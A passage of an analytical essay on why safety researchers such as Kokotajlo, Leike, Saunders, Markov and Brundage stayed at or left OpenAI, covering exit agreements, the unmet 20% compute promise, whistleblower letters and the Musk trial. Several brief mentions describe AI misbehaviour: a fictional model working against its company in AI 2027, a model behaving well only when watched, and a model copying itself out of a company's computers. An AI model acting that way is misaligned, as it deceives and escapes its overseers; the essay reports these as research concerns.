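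The provision shows that OpenAI had arranged for the people best placed to judge its conduct to keep quiet about it. It isn't evidence that the company was becoming less responsible while Kokotajlo worked there, because it dated from 2019, three years before he joined. Its history also bears on the argument that researchers can influence a company from inside. The provision survived for five years in a company full of people who cared about such things, perhaps because few of them understood what they would have to sign. OpenAI dropped it less than a week after it became public. Angry staff helped, but they were angry because of what they had read in Vox.

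### Second thoughts

Kokotajlo kept the shares. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he hadn't expected to, and that he had been "very tempted" to sign. OpenAI paid so well that his children would be fine either way, so he and his wife saw the equity mainly as money they could give away. Another argument for signing was that he could criticise the company anyway, since it probably wouldn't sue or take the equity. In the end they decided to take a stand by not signing. He believed the company he had just left was on a path to ruin for the world and wasn't living up to its own ideals, and under its paperwork, he would lose his money if he said so. "I don't know if it's the right call," he said, but he thought it made more sense to someone who shared his beliefs about AGI.

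Readers of the LessWrong thread had disagreed about this too. One wondered whether Kokotajlo's freedom to speak was worth more than the good the money could have done. Another answered that it plainly was, because someone who has secretly promised not to criticise a major AI company shouldn't hold a leading post in AI safety or policy, and Kokotajlo had a decent chance of holding one. I find the second argument more convincing, and Kokotajlo's later role as head of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, supports it.

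In 2024, when Kokotajlo thought the money was gone, he wrote that he didn't know whether giving it up had been worthwhile, and he was still unsure after he got it back. His doubt is mild evidence that he isn't simply defending an expensive choice. He is firmer about the years before, saying that he doesn't regret joining OpenAI but does regret not leaving when he first thought of it, before the board crisis. By his own account, the hope kept him there at least five months too long. That is easier to say in hindsight, because in the autumn of 2023 nobody knew how the crisis would end, and a board willing to dismiss the chief executive might have looked like a reason for hope.

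*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that finds evidence, though not proof, that its best model is working against it. The safety team wants to stop using the model, but the executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is two months behind. The scenario has two endings, and in the one that Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought most plausible, OpenBrain carries on. In 2022 Kokotajlo had hoped that a real company in roughly that position would stop.

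By September 2025, he thought AGI was more likely to arrive around 2029, later than he had expected when he resigned. He changed his estimate partly because research had cast doubt on how much AI was already speeding up AI researchers' work. He put the chance of a good outcome at 25% or 30%, but warned against taking the number too seriously.

In August 2026 he told Lawfare that a recent petition had encouraged him. About a thousand employees of AI companies had signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. It said that governments should be able to slow AI development down and should coordinate this internationally. Until recently, he said, the companies had basically planned to race ahead. This is some evidence for his old prediction, since OpenAI was by then much closer to AGI and was at least saying more responsible things. But endorsing governments' power to slow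 development falls far short of slowing down, and Kokotajlo no longer relies on the companies to do it by themselves. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the policy proposal he was discussing with Lawfare, the delay comes from a deal between the United States and China.

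## Jan Leike: a long disagreement that ended in resignation

Jan Leike led the kind of research that Kokotajlo wanted OpenAI to take more seriously. He joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind and ran its alignment work. From July 2023, he led the Superalignment team with Sutskever. He had earlier helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people choose the answers they prefer from a model and the model learns from their choices. OpenAI used it to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT.

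Saunders and Kokotajlo said almost nothing in public about why they stayed until after they had left. Leike talked about his reasons for hours while he was still in the job, in two interviews on the Superalignment plan in the summer of 2023. Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, interviewed him for listeners who already knew the field, and Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed him for people new to it. Leike resigned in May 2024 and explained why in a thread on X on 17 May.

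### The thread

Leike wrote that leaving was one of the hardest things he had ever done, because people urgently need to figure out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. He had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do that research.

Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’* quotes Leike as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He didn't say when the disagreement began or what caused the breaking point, but he did date two of his complaints. Safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products" over the past years, as Goldman and Kahn reported, while his team had been "sailing against the wind" only for the past few months, when it was sometimes short of computing power. Perhaps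 he could tolerate the first problem as long as his team could do its research, and left when it no longer could. That would explain why he resigned in 2024 and not in 2022, though he doesn't say so himself.

In the rest of the thread, Leike called building machines smarter than people inherently dangerous and said OpenAI had to become a "safety-first AGI company", but he didn't ask it to stop building them. He told its employees that he believed they could change the culture and that he was counting on them. OpenAI's staff had shown in November 2023 that they could get their way by acting together, which helps explain why he appealed to them after failing to change the culture himself from one of the company's most senior safety jobs.

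Piper's first report on OpenAI's exit agreement, which barred departing staff from criticising the company, came out the same day. Leike doesn't seem to have said whether he had signed it.

### What he had said the summer before

When Wiblin asked Leike for the best argument against his approach, one objection Leike offered was that he did this work at an AI lab, where he would face competing incentives. He answered that labs are among the best places for it, because researchers there see the technology as it develops. OpenAI had GPT-4 eight months before the public did, and his team had spent time finding out what it could and couldn't do. He added that labs have plenty of money and a reason to spend it on alignment. Wiblin didn't share the objection either.

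Another reason Leike gave Filan was that he could work closely with OpenAI's other teams. The Superalignment team studied problems that no model had yet, so it risked producing useless research. He thought that if its methods were any good, they should help align GPT-5, and that he could find out only by working with the people building it.

None of this was specific to OpenAI, but Leike also had reasons to trust that company. He told Wiblin that OpenAI's promise of computing power showed it was "actually really serious about this problem", since nobody had forced it to make one. Wiblin asked what would happen if Leike warned his colleagues that a model was unsafe and was overruled for commercial reasons. Leike pointed to OpenAI's internal safety reviews and to its non-profit board, which could refuse to release a model even if releasing it would be profitable.

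He also thought AI able to do research was coming whether or not OpenAI built it. If OpenAI stopped, its competitors might continue. If the five biggest developers all promised to stop, start-ups would appear, and better chips would keep making it cheaper for them to catch up. This resembles the race argument, but Leike used it to explain why someone had to solve alignment quickly, not to defend OpenAI for building the models.

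The table compares these reasons with the thread.

| What he said in 2023 | What he did with it in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| The problem is urgent, and AI could go very badly | Repeats it |
| AI labs are among the best places to work on it | Drops it, and mentions only OpenAI, which he once thought the best place |
| OpenAI is serious about the problem | Reverses it |
| With a good plan, his team could get more computing power | Reverses it |
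| OpenAI's board can block an unsafe release | Drops it |
| Others will build the technology anyway | Drops it |
| Working beside other OpenAI teams keeps the research useful | Drops it |

Both reversals are about how OpenAI treated his team, which he was well placed to observe. He does not argue in the thread against working at a lab in general.

By May 2024, the board had tried to dismiss Altman as chief executive and failed. During that crisis, about four months after citing the board as a safeguard, Leike posted on X that he thought it should resign. Nearly everyone else at OpenAI signed the staff letter backing Altman, but Leike's name was not on it, according to Fast Company Middle East. The article treats this as a sign that his problems with Altman went back further. They may have, but a missing signature is weak evidence, and Leike wasn't siding with the directors, since he wanted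 them to resign. He doesn't appear to have explained why he didn't sign. He may have disliked the threat to leave for Microsoft, or the demand that Altman return.

### How long is "quite some time"?

If the disagreement was years old by May 2024, it had already begun when Leike told Wiblin that OpenAI was serious. His remarks at the time show traces of it. In March 2023 he had asked on Twitter whether people could pause and think before they scrambled to integrate language models everywhere in the economy. A few days later OpenAI announced that GPT-4 could connect to outside services through plug-ins. A listener asked whether this pointed to a disagreement inside the company. Leike said that the tweet had been ambiguous, that plug-ins allowed nothing fundamentally new, and that the people responsible for them sat next to his team and had thought about the risks. But he also said it would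 probably have been better to release ChatGPT, OpenAI's most successful product, a little later.

Leike described to Filan how he feared a release might go wrong. A company has a capable model that is probably aligned, but a few experts are still worried. Releasing it would bring in a billion dollars a week. The company holds off for a week, then another, while the experts run inconclusive tests and the pressure to release grows. His remedy was to get much better at measuring how aligned a model is, so that the experts could report evidence and not just a worry. That would help only if the company paid for the measurements and acted on them.

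He may have kept quiet about worse disagreements. Both interviews advertised jobs on his team, and when Wiblin said he dreamed of bringing it lots of good applicants, Leike said that was his dream too. Employees who criticise their managers on a podcast also risk trouble at work. But he may equally have meant what he said. He had argued for years that the company should put more into safety, and it had just promised a fifth of its computing power, so he had good reason to think he was winning the argument.

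### The promise of 20%

OpenAI had promised the effort 20% of the computing power "secured to date", to be used over four years. Leike said this covered all the chips OpenAI could use in July 2023 and all those it had on order. He told Filan that the figure had to be big enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but not so big that the company could no longer train leading models. He thought it might be more than everyone else's investment in alignment combined. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, a blog post from that summer, was deeply sceptical of the team's plan but called the promise "a real and meaningful commitment".

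The plan depended on computing power more than most research does. Leike told Filan that the idea was to turn computing power into alignment. OpenAI had already used the method Saunders worked on to generate explanations for all of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, a small older model. Most of the explanations were poor, and Leike said that doing the same for GPT-4 would be really expensive. The team planned to run automated researchers at a later stage, and twice as many chips can run twice as many of them.

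The promise was vague for something so central. It referred to a fixed amount of computing power, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company bought more chips. Suppose it came to 20 units spread evenly over four years, and OpenAI's yearly supply began at 100 units and doubled each year. The five units a year would be 5% of the supply in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth. One of Wiblin's listeners had noticed this. Leike answered that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment. That comparison is fair for judging how much research the computing power would support, but it is less reassuring to anyone worried that safety work will fall behind the models. He added that the computing power was for the alignment problem and not necessarily for his team, since another group might be better at running his team's methods on a large scale.

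Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the Superalignment team never got anything close to 20%, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. It received a much smaller share through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Teams could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely turned the Superalignment team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually told the team, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said that a lack of computing power had held up its more ambitious ideas.

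Kahn's sources all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or equity, and they probably sympathised with the team. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But the sources' account fits Leike's thread and The New Yorker's later figure of 1% to 2%.

OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it hadn't broken its promise by May 2024. One source told Kahn that nobody had said how to calculate the 20%, and that it might have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. A slow start would also have been sensible, because Leike had told Wiblin that none of the team's methods was ready to run on a large scale, and had told Filan that the team might need much less than the full amount. But OpenAI then disbanded the team with more than three years to go, before the team could receive the rest.

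The refusals matter more to Leike's decision than the percentage does. In 2023 he was "pretty confident" that if his team ever needed more than its 20%, it could get more by showing what it would do with it. But the team couldn't get extra chips even while it was far below 20%. The managers may have had good reasons, since every team at an AI company wants more chips and some of the requests may have been weak. Still, Leike's prediction about his employer had failed within a year, and few of the other people who left OpenAI had anything so easy to check.

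Kahn's sources gave different accounts of when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after the board crisis, but one said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. If the five are right, Leike saw the situation deteriorate and resigned within about six months. If the shortage was there from the beginning, he had evidence against his view of OpenAI soon after he expressed it to Wiblin, and stayed for most of a year. His own phrase, "over the past few months", fits the five's account better. Both accounts could be true, since the team could have been short of chips from the start and then had even fewer.

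The sources' explanation was that Sutskever, who stopped working at OpenAI after the crisis, had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments about chips. If so, the team's resources had depended on one co-founder's influence, and the company's public promise was a poor substitute. This counts against the inside-influence argument, because Leike was head of alignment and could cite a published commitment, yet he still couldn't get the chips.

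### OpenAI's reply

Altman replied first. He said he was "super appreciative" of what Leike had done for OpenAI's safety culture. He added, "He's right," and said the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. He promised a longer post.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote a reply thanking Leike and saying that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing the models it was building much more than theories about how to make later ones safe. Kahn quotes nothing from the reply about computing power.

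Leike had told Wiblin again and again that he wanted to try every idea and measure the results, and he saw GPT-5 as a good testing ground. So if Altman and Brockman meant to contrast testing with theory, the contrast didn't fit him very well. He differed from them over which problems to work on. Superalignment was for problems that current models didn't have, such as a clever model behaving well only when someone is watching. Testing each new model carefully is good practice, but a model like that would pass the tests. Leike wanted to deliberately train deceptive models to find out whether his team could catch them, which takes people and chips but doesn't contribute to the next product.

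This also shows a weakness in one of his reasons for working at a lab. He had said that AI companies have an incentive to pay for alignment, but that incentive was much stronger for work that customers would notice. His best evidence was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models more useful and therefore easier to sell. He told Filan that after ChatGPT's success, the work of aligning current models had spread to other teams and involved probably more than a hundred people. The Superalignment team had about 20.

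### From OpenAI to Anthropic

On 28 May 2024, eleven days after the thread, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission", as *The Breaking Point* (2025) quotes him. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* lists three subjects he planned to work on there: scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone; weak-to-strong generalisation, which asks whether a strong model can learn the right behaviour from a weaker supervisor; and automating alignment research. All three came from the plan he had described in 2023.

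So Leike changed his mind about OpenAI but still believed that this work belongs inside a frontier lab. That was a small change in his views. In 2023 he had told Wiblin that OpenAI wasn't the only place to do good alignment work, and had recommended Anthropic and Google DeepMind to people his own team couldn't hire. He had also written one of the main papers on learning from human feedback with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

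There is a good case for Leike's decision to move to Anthropic rather than leave AI companies altogether. He had learned that OpenAI's managers wouldn't give his team chips, but that was little evidence of how Anthropic's managers would act. His research still needed the largest models and a great deal of computing power, which universities and non-profits mostly don't have.

But some of what went wrong at OpenAI could go wrong at any lab. Anthropic also sells its models, and a safety team there also depends on executives for its chips. The company Leike imagined, which was losing a billion dollars for every week of delay, could have been any lab. In 2023 he had also named useful work that people could do outside the labs, such as testing whether a model could copy itself out of a company's computers, studying the insides of smaller models, or working on mathematical theory. He said that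 audits had to come from outside the lab, because "it's so easy to convince yourself" of whatever you have an incentive to believe. He was talking about whether a model is safe, but the warning also applies to a researcher deciding whether his next employer is safe. Saunders, who had worked under him, wrote later in 2024 that he didn't want to join another lab and hope for the best.

Leike could probably have answered this, since he had worked inside one lab and presumably had some idea what to ask another. He doesn't seem to have said publicly what assurances Anthropic gave him, or what would make him leave.

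He has said little about staying there, either. In November 2025, evhub (2025) thanked him and 18 others for comments and discussion on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff. In it, evhub describes current models as mostly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. The acknowledgement doesn't show whether Leike agreed. The title is probably gloomier than one he would have chosen in 2023, when he told Wiblin that his own approach was "pretty likely going to work". Even then, he accepted a range of 10% to 90% for the chance of a very bad outcome.

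The nearest thing to a statement of his own is a post on X from 8 May 2026, in which Leike (2026) announced that he was starting a new research project at Anthropic and was very excited about it. He wrote that many things are needed for AGI to go well and "alignment is only one of them". He had told Wiblin much the same in 2023, when he also wanted governments involved and some democratic say over what AI companies build, so the post is weak evidence that he had become less confident in technical research by itself. It shows that he still expected to do useful work inside a frontier lab two years after leaving OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that when Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, the company's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, agreed with Coxon's warning and said that Anthropic had no plan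 yet. At OpenAI, Leike had set himself a deadline of mid-2027 for solving the alignment problem.

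## Joint statements by former OpenAI employees, 2024 and 2025

Leike criticised OpenAI individually. Saunders and Kokotajlo did too, but they also joined other former employees in a public letter in June 2024, then wrote together to California's leaders, and joined former employees again in a court brief in April 2025. A joint statement can contain only what everyone is willing to sign, so it leaves out most private doubts. Several signatories probably shared the motives it gives, though they chose them to persuade an audience. The three documents have 27 signatures, including three each from Saunders and Kokotajlo and two each from Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright, who signed both the public letter and the brief. Six signatures were anonymous, so the number of people who signed is between 15 and 21.

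### The right to warn

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements became public. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The others were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier been at Anthropic. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

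The signatories gave several reasons why insiders keep quiet. Broad confidentiality agreements stop them from taking a concern to anyone except the company that may be ignoring it. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't yet regulated. Some signatories also feared retaliation. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that this fear was real. Nanda was the only current employee of any company to sign by name.

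The signatories asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish critics by interfering with their vested equity. They wanted an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and a culture in which staff could raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. In return, they accepted that once a company had set up a proper anonymous channel, employees should use it first. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, but the signatories wanted a channel that also led outside the company.

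The letter's signatories don't explain why anyone stayed at a lab, but they suggest one possible reason when they describe AI companies' current and former employees as "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". In this version of the inside-influence argument, an employee is useful as a witness even if she never changes a decision. However, under the agreements the letter describes, she could report what she saw only to the company itself.

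The last request also leaves it unclear who decides that the other routes have failed. A researcher who thinks a dangerous release is days away may feel that she has tried everything, but her employer may still treat her disclosure as a leak. A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. Three fired OpenAI employees told NPR that the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI denied this and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. The researchers also warned that their dismissal would make other safety workers afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). That could happen even if OpenAI's account is right, since colleagues who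 don't know the details can only guess what is allowed.

### Two sentences to California's leaders

Eleven weeks after asking the companies for promises, Saunders and Kokotajlo asked California to pass SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to publish a safety protocol and protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of catastrophe to the state's attorney general. OpenAI opposed the bill. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and two legislative leaders, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) called the company's opposition disappointing but not surprising.

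They said they had joined OpenAI because they wanted to ensure the safety of the powerful systems it was developing, and had resigned because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop" those systems.

Both men have given longer accounts that agree with the letter, but it leaves out Kokotajlo's hope that OpenAI would improve and Saunders's worry that OpenAI was like the Titanic. In the letter, they seem simply to have trusted OpenAI and then stopped. It omits the years when they had doubts but stayed, which would only have confused a governor deciding whether to sign a bill.

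The letter also lists reasons to distrust OpenAI, not all of which explain why the two men left. The list includes the exit agreement and Leike's criticism of the company's safety culture, which he published after both had left. They also wrote that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India "in direct violation" of its safety procedures. This was the Bing test that Kokotajlo had described second-hand in June and Microsoft had disputed. In August the two men stated the claim without qualification, though the only source they cited was the *New York Times* report of his account. They may have had better evidence by then, or they may have written more confidently because they were arguing for a bill.

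The day before, OpenAI (2024) had told the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, in a letter that it supported federal regulation. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that Congress had no intention of passing meaningful rules. They dismissed as "contrived" the fear that developers would leave California, since the bill covered anyone who did business there. Their best argument was that OpenAI had already voluntarily promised to do most of what SB 1047 required. The main difference was that, under the bill, the public could check whether a company kept its promises and the state could act if it broke them.

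The two men had resigned over doubts that OpenAI would keep its word when doing so went against its interests, and now it was opposing a bill that would have held it to its word. A company can dislike such a bill without planning to break its promises, because vague wording and lawsuits are expensive even for honest companies. OpenAI's opposition came too late to explain the resignations, but it probably made the two men more confident that they had been right. They still ended by hoping that with appropriate regulation OpenAI "may yet live up to its mission statement". Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

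### Non-profit control as a reason to join

In April 2025 twelve former employees described a more specific reason for trusting OpenAI: a charity controlled it. OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but had to cap their profits, and the non-profit remained in charge, as NBC San Diego explained. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, a business that has to balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit would own shares in the new corporation but no longer control it.

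Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, was suing to stop the change. The twelve asked the court to let them file an amicus brief, which offers the judge information or arguments from people who are not parties to the case. Most had worked on safety or policy, according to Goldman (2025) in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. They included Steven Adler, Rosie Campbell and Richard Ngo, as well as the four who had signed the 2024 letter.

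According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, the former employees said that OpenAI had used non-profit control as an important recruiting tool, particularly with people who worried about safety, and that some recruits had turned down Google or Anthropic because of it. They pointed to OpenAI's charter, which publicly commits it to developing AGI for the benefit of everyone, and to Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 that the non-profit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

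This mattered so much to safety staff because OpenAI's charter promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that took safety seriously if it came close to building AGI first. People who worried about a race could therefore join OpenAI and believe that it was willing to let someone else build AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The twelve argued that shareholders in control of the company would want it to keep competing, so if it fell behind, it would race to catch up and might cut corners on safety.

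The twelve wrote this in hindsight, to stop a restructuring, but some evidence from the time supports their account. Leike had cited the non-profit board as a safeguard in 2023, while he still worked at OpenAI. When he heard of the restructuring plan, he wrote that this was "not what I signed up for". Turning down a rival's job is also better evidence that the charter mattered than saying so years later, though people choose between jobs for several reasons.

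The brief is less convincing as an account of OpenAI's staff in general, because nearly all of them threatened to quit when the board dismissed Altman. Even if they valued a board that could overrule him, most evidently cared more about Altman, the company or their shares in it.

The 2025 brief is also slightly at odds with the letter of June 2024, whose signatories wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to secure effective oversight of AI companies. OpenAI's non-profit was the best-known such structure. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright signed both statements. They could consistently think that non-profit control is necessary but not sufficient. But they had watched it fail in 2023, and by 2025 they were defending a safeguard in which they had little confidence, so the brief is better evidence of why they joined than of what they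 still believed when they left.

### Todor Markov's declaration

One of the twelve, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov, added his own three-page declaration. A federal court can treat a declaration as evidence, and a witness who knowingly lies in one risks prosecution for perjury. Markov wrote that he lost trust in Altman over the exit agreements. According to Futurism, Altman denied at a staff meeting that he knew about the equity clause, just before Vox published the papers he had signed. Markov concluded that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees", and was therefore probably lying about other things, including his commitment to the charter.

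He also wrote that OpenAI had used the charter as a smoke screen, "something to attract and retain idealistic talent", and that the charter did nothing to limit the company's growth. The plan to restructure convinced him that this had been true all along.

The risk of perjury makes it more likely that Markov reported the meeting accurately, but it isn't evidence that his conclusion was right. Even if Altman lied about the exit terms, he could have meant what he said about the charter in 2018 and found it inconvenient later, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion. The smoke-screen theory is also comfortable for a former employee, because someone the company deceived has less to explain than someone who overlooked the warning signs. The theory could still be true. By using the word "retain", Markov was claiming that the charter kept people at OpenAI after they had reason to leave, and few other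 former employees have said so directly.

Markov had a financial reason to keep quiet. He told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. But he now worked for Anthropic, a competitor. He said on X that his position had nothing to do with Musk and that the non-profit needed to keep control.

OpenAI didn't comment on what he had said about Altman. It replied to the brief that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same". It added that Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked, was structured as a public benefit corporation. The comparison is partly fair, but Anthropic had never told recruits that a charity would control it. The twelve also objected that the non-profit would lose its authority, which could happen even if it survived and became very rich.

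Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues". The assertions about why people joined make the brief useful for studying their motives, but OpenAI's lawyers never had to challenge them because she refused it.

### The restructuring and the trial

In May 2025, after widespread objections, OpenAI revised its plan so that the business would still become a public benefit corporation but the non-profit would keep control of it. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the original plan, was only partly reassured. In 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin*, he warned of a slippery slope toward profits becoming the end instead of the means. OpenAI completed the conversion that October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About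 ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The non-profit formally kept control, which the twelve said had attracted them.

Musk's case came to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and Campbell testified for him on 7 May. Her testimony, unlike the brief, was subject to cross-examination. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had drawn her to the company, and that she saw the company come to focus less on research and more on products. After Altman's return, she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, but this was apparently not enough to make her leave. She stayed for about another year, until OpenAI dissolved her team and she saw no other job there that would let her do the work she wanted.

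On cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked whether she understood that developing AI took enormous computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That answer makes sense only if the mission is for AGI to go well, whoever builds it. If OpenAI has to build AGI itself, it needs the computing power and investors to pay for it.

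The jury also saw recorded testimony from Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman. She had been "cautiously optimistic" about the non-profit structure when she joined the board in 2018, but the structure depended on executives keeping the directors informed, and she came to doubt what Altman told them. Safety staff who relied on the board were therefore also relying on Altman's honesty.

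Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, was another witness with a record of speaking up about safety, and he still worked at the company. He described challenging Musk at a meeting in February 2018 for wanting to rush towards AGI, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues, including Dario Amodei, gave Achiam a golden statuette of a donkey's hindquarters, inscribed with the advice never to stop being a jackass for safety. The story suited OpenAI because it made Musk look like the reckless one. By early July, Achiam had also left OpenAI, according to 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026).

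Judge Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", SecurityWeek reported. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted its advisory verdict on 18 May. The jury therefore didn't have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

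## Miles Brundage, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler: when working from inside seemed to lose its value

When Rosie Campbell left OpenAI in late 2024, she thanked the company for supporting her research, though she testified for Musk in 2026. Miles Brundage, who had worked closely with her, had left a few weeks earlier, also on good terms. Steven Adler left in November 2024 and announced it in January 2025, in a much gloomier statement about the whole industry. None of the three seems to have accused OpenAI of lying or breaking a promise when they left. Brundage and Campbell said they could now do more good elsewhere, so they were still applying the inside-influence argument but now concluded that they should leave.

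On this argument, staying is better if a researcher would achieve more at the lab than by working on the same problem elsewhere, after subtracting how much her work and reputation speed the lab up. The comparison also includes what happens to her job if she leaves, since the lab might give it to someone else or leave it unfilled. How dangerous the lab is doesn't settle the question. It also matters whether the lab listens to her and has a use for her, so she could be right to stay at a reckless company or to leave a careful one.

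A safety researcher inside a company needs some way to affect what happens, such as access to decision-makers or the freedom to publish what she learns so that governments and other labs can use it. She probably also needs colleagues who will back her up when she objects, and a team whose job is to do the work. How much each condition matters depends on her job. An engineer who builds a better safety test can do without publishing as long as the company uses the test, but a policy researcher whose readers are mostly in government needs to publish. Leaving can also become more attractive when nothing inside the company has changed, because work outside has become more valuable.

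### What Brundage relied on

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, an essay published in October 2024, Brundage recalled staying up all night writing down thoughts about OpenAI after its founders announced it in December 2015. He worked there for more than six years, first as a research scientist and then as head of policy research. By the end he had what he called "essentially my dream job", advising the executives and the board on "AGI readiness", by which he meant being ready to develop, release and govern increasingly capable AI safely.

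Brundage's teams started OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. They also drove the first several system cards, the reports OpenAI publishes with a model about its risks and tests. So Brundage had better evidence than most people who argue that researchers can influence a company from inside, since he could name practices his teams had created.

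In 2019, when OpenAI set up its profit-making company, Brundage wrote about why he was willing to stay. He said the new company had worried him at first, because OpenAI's non-profit status was part of what had attracted him. He came round after looking into the details, which he thought included many steps to keep the organisation centred on its mission. He was also reassured that so many colleagues had already raised the same concern, since "ultimately this is a matter of culture".

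Few people who later left OpenAI have such an early statement on record. The twelve former employees gave a different reason in their 2025 court brief, which was that a charity controlled the business. Brundage cared about the charity too, but he trusted his colleagues at least as much. Colleagues can leave, however, and by October 2024 only five of the 29 OpenAI authors on four papers he had co-written in 2019 and 2020 were still at the company. Five years is a long time at a young company, and people had left for many different reasons, but two of them, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had left to start Anthropic.

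In November 2023 Brundage was among the earliest to sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return. An early signature is better evidence of a person's own views than a late one, because the last few hundred people to sign were joining nearly everyone they worked with. Still, it doesn't show that he thought the board had been wrong about Altman. He may have believed that OpenAI's safety depended on its staff and feared that they would all scatter. This is a guess, since he doesn't mention the letter or the crisis in his essay, though he does call recent additions to the board "steps in the right direction".

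### Why he left

Brundage gave several reasons for leaving and said it was hard to tell which mattered most. One was that he could no longer publish on all the topics he considered important, because OpenAI had become so prominent and so many people reviewed its output from different angles. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but he said "for me the constraints have become too much".

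Unlike Kokotajlo, who had complained about the communications and lobbying staff, Brundage blamed nobody. Fortune (2024) connected his complaint with an episode before the board crisis, when Altman rebuked Helen Toner for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Toner was a director, not an employee, so this doesn't explain what happened to Brundage's own work. But anyone at OpenAI who heard about it would probably have thought harder before publishing something similar.

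He also wanted to be less biased. He had tried to be impartial about OpenAI but wrote that he was "sure there has been some bias", and that people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. This was a particular problem for his main message, that AI was improving very quickly and governments needed to act sooner, because people often dismiss that as hype when it comes from industry.

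He had come to think this message mattered more than he once believed. A few years earlier he had told effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in when AI will reach various abilities, that forecasting wasn't necessarily the best use of their time, because many of the right policies would be the same whatever the date. By 2024 he thought most policymakers wouldn't act unless they saw the situation as urgent. He also expected dozens of companies to have systems that could pose catastrophic risks within a few years, and an adviser to one company can do little about the others. Both beliefs made working outside OpenAI seem more valuable, whether or not the company had become any worse.

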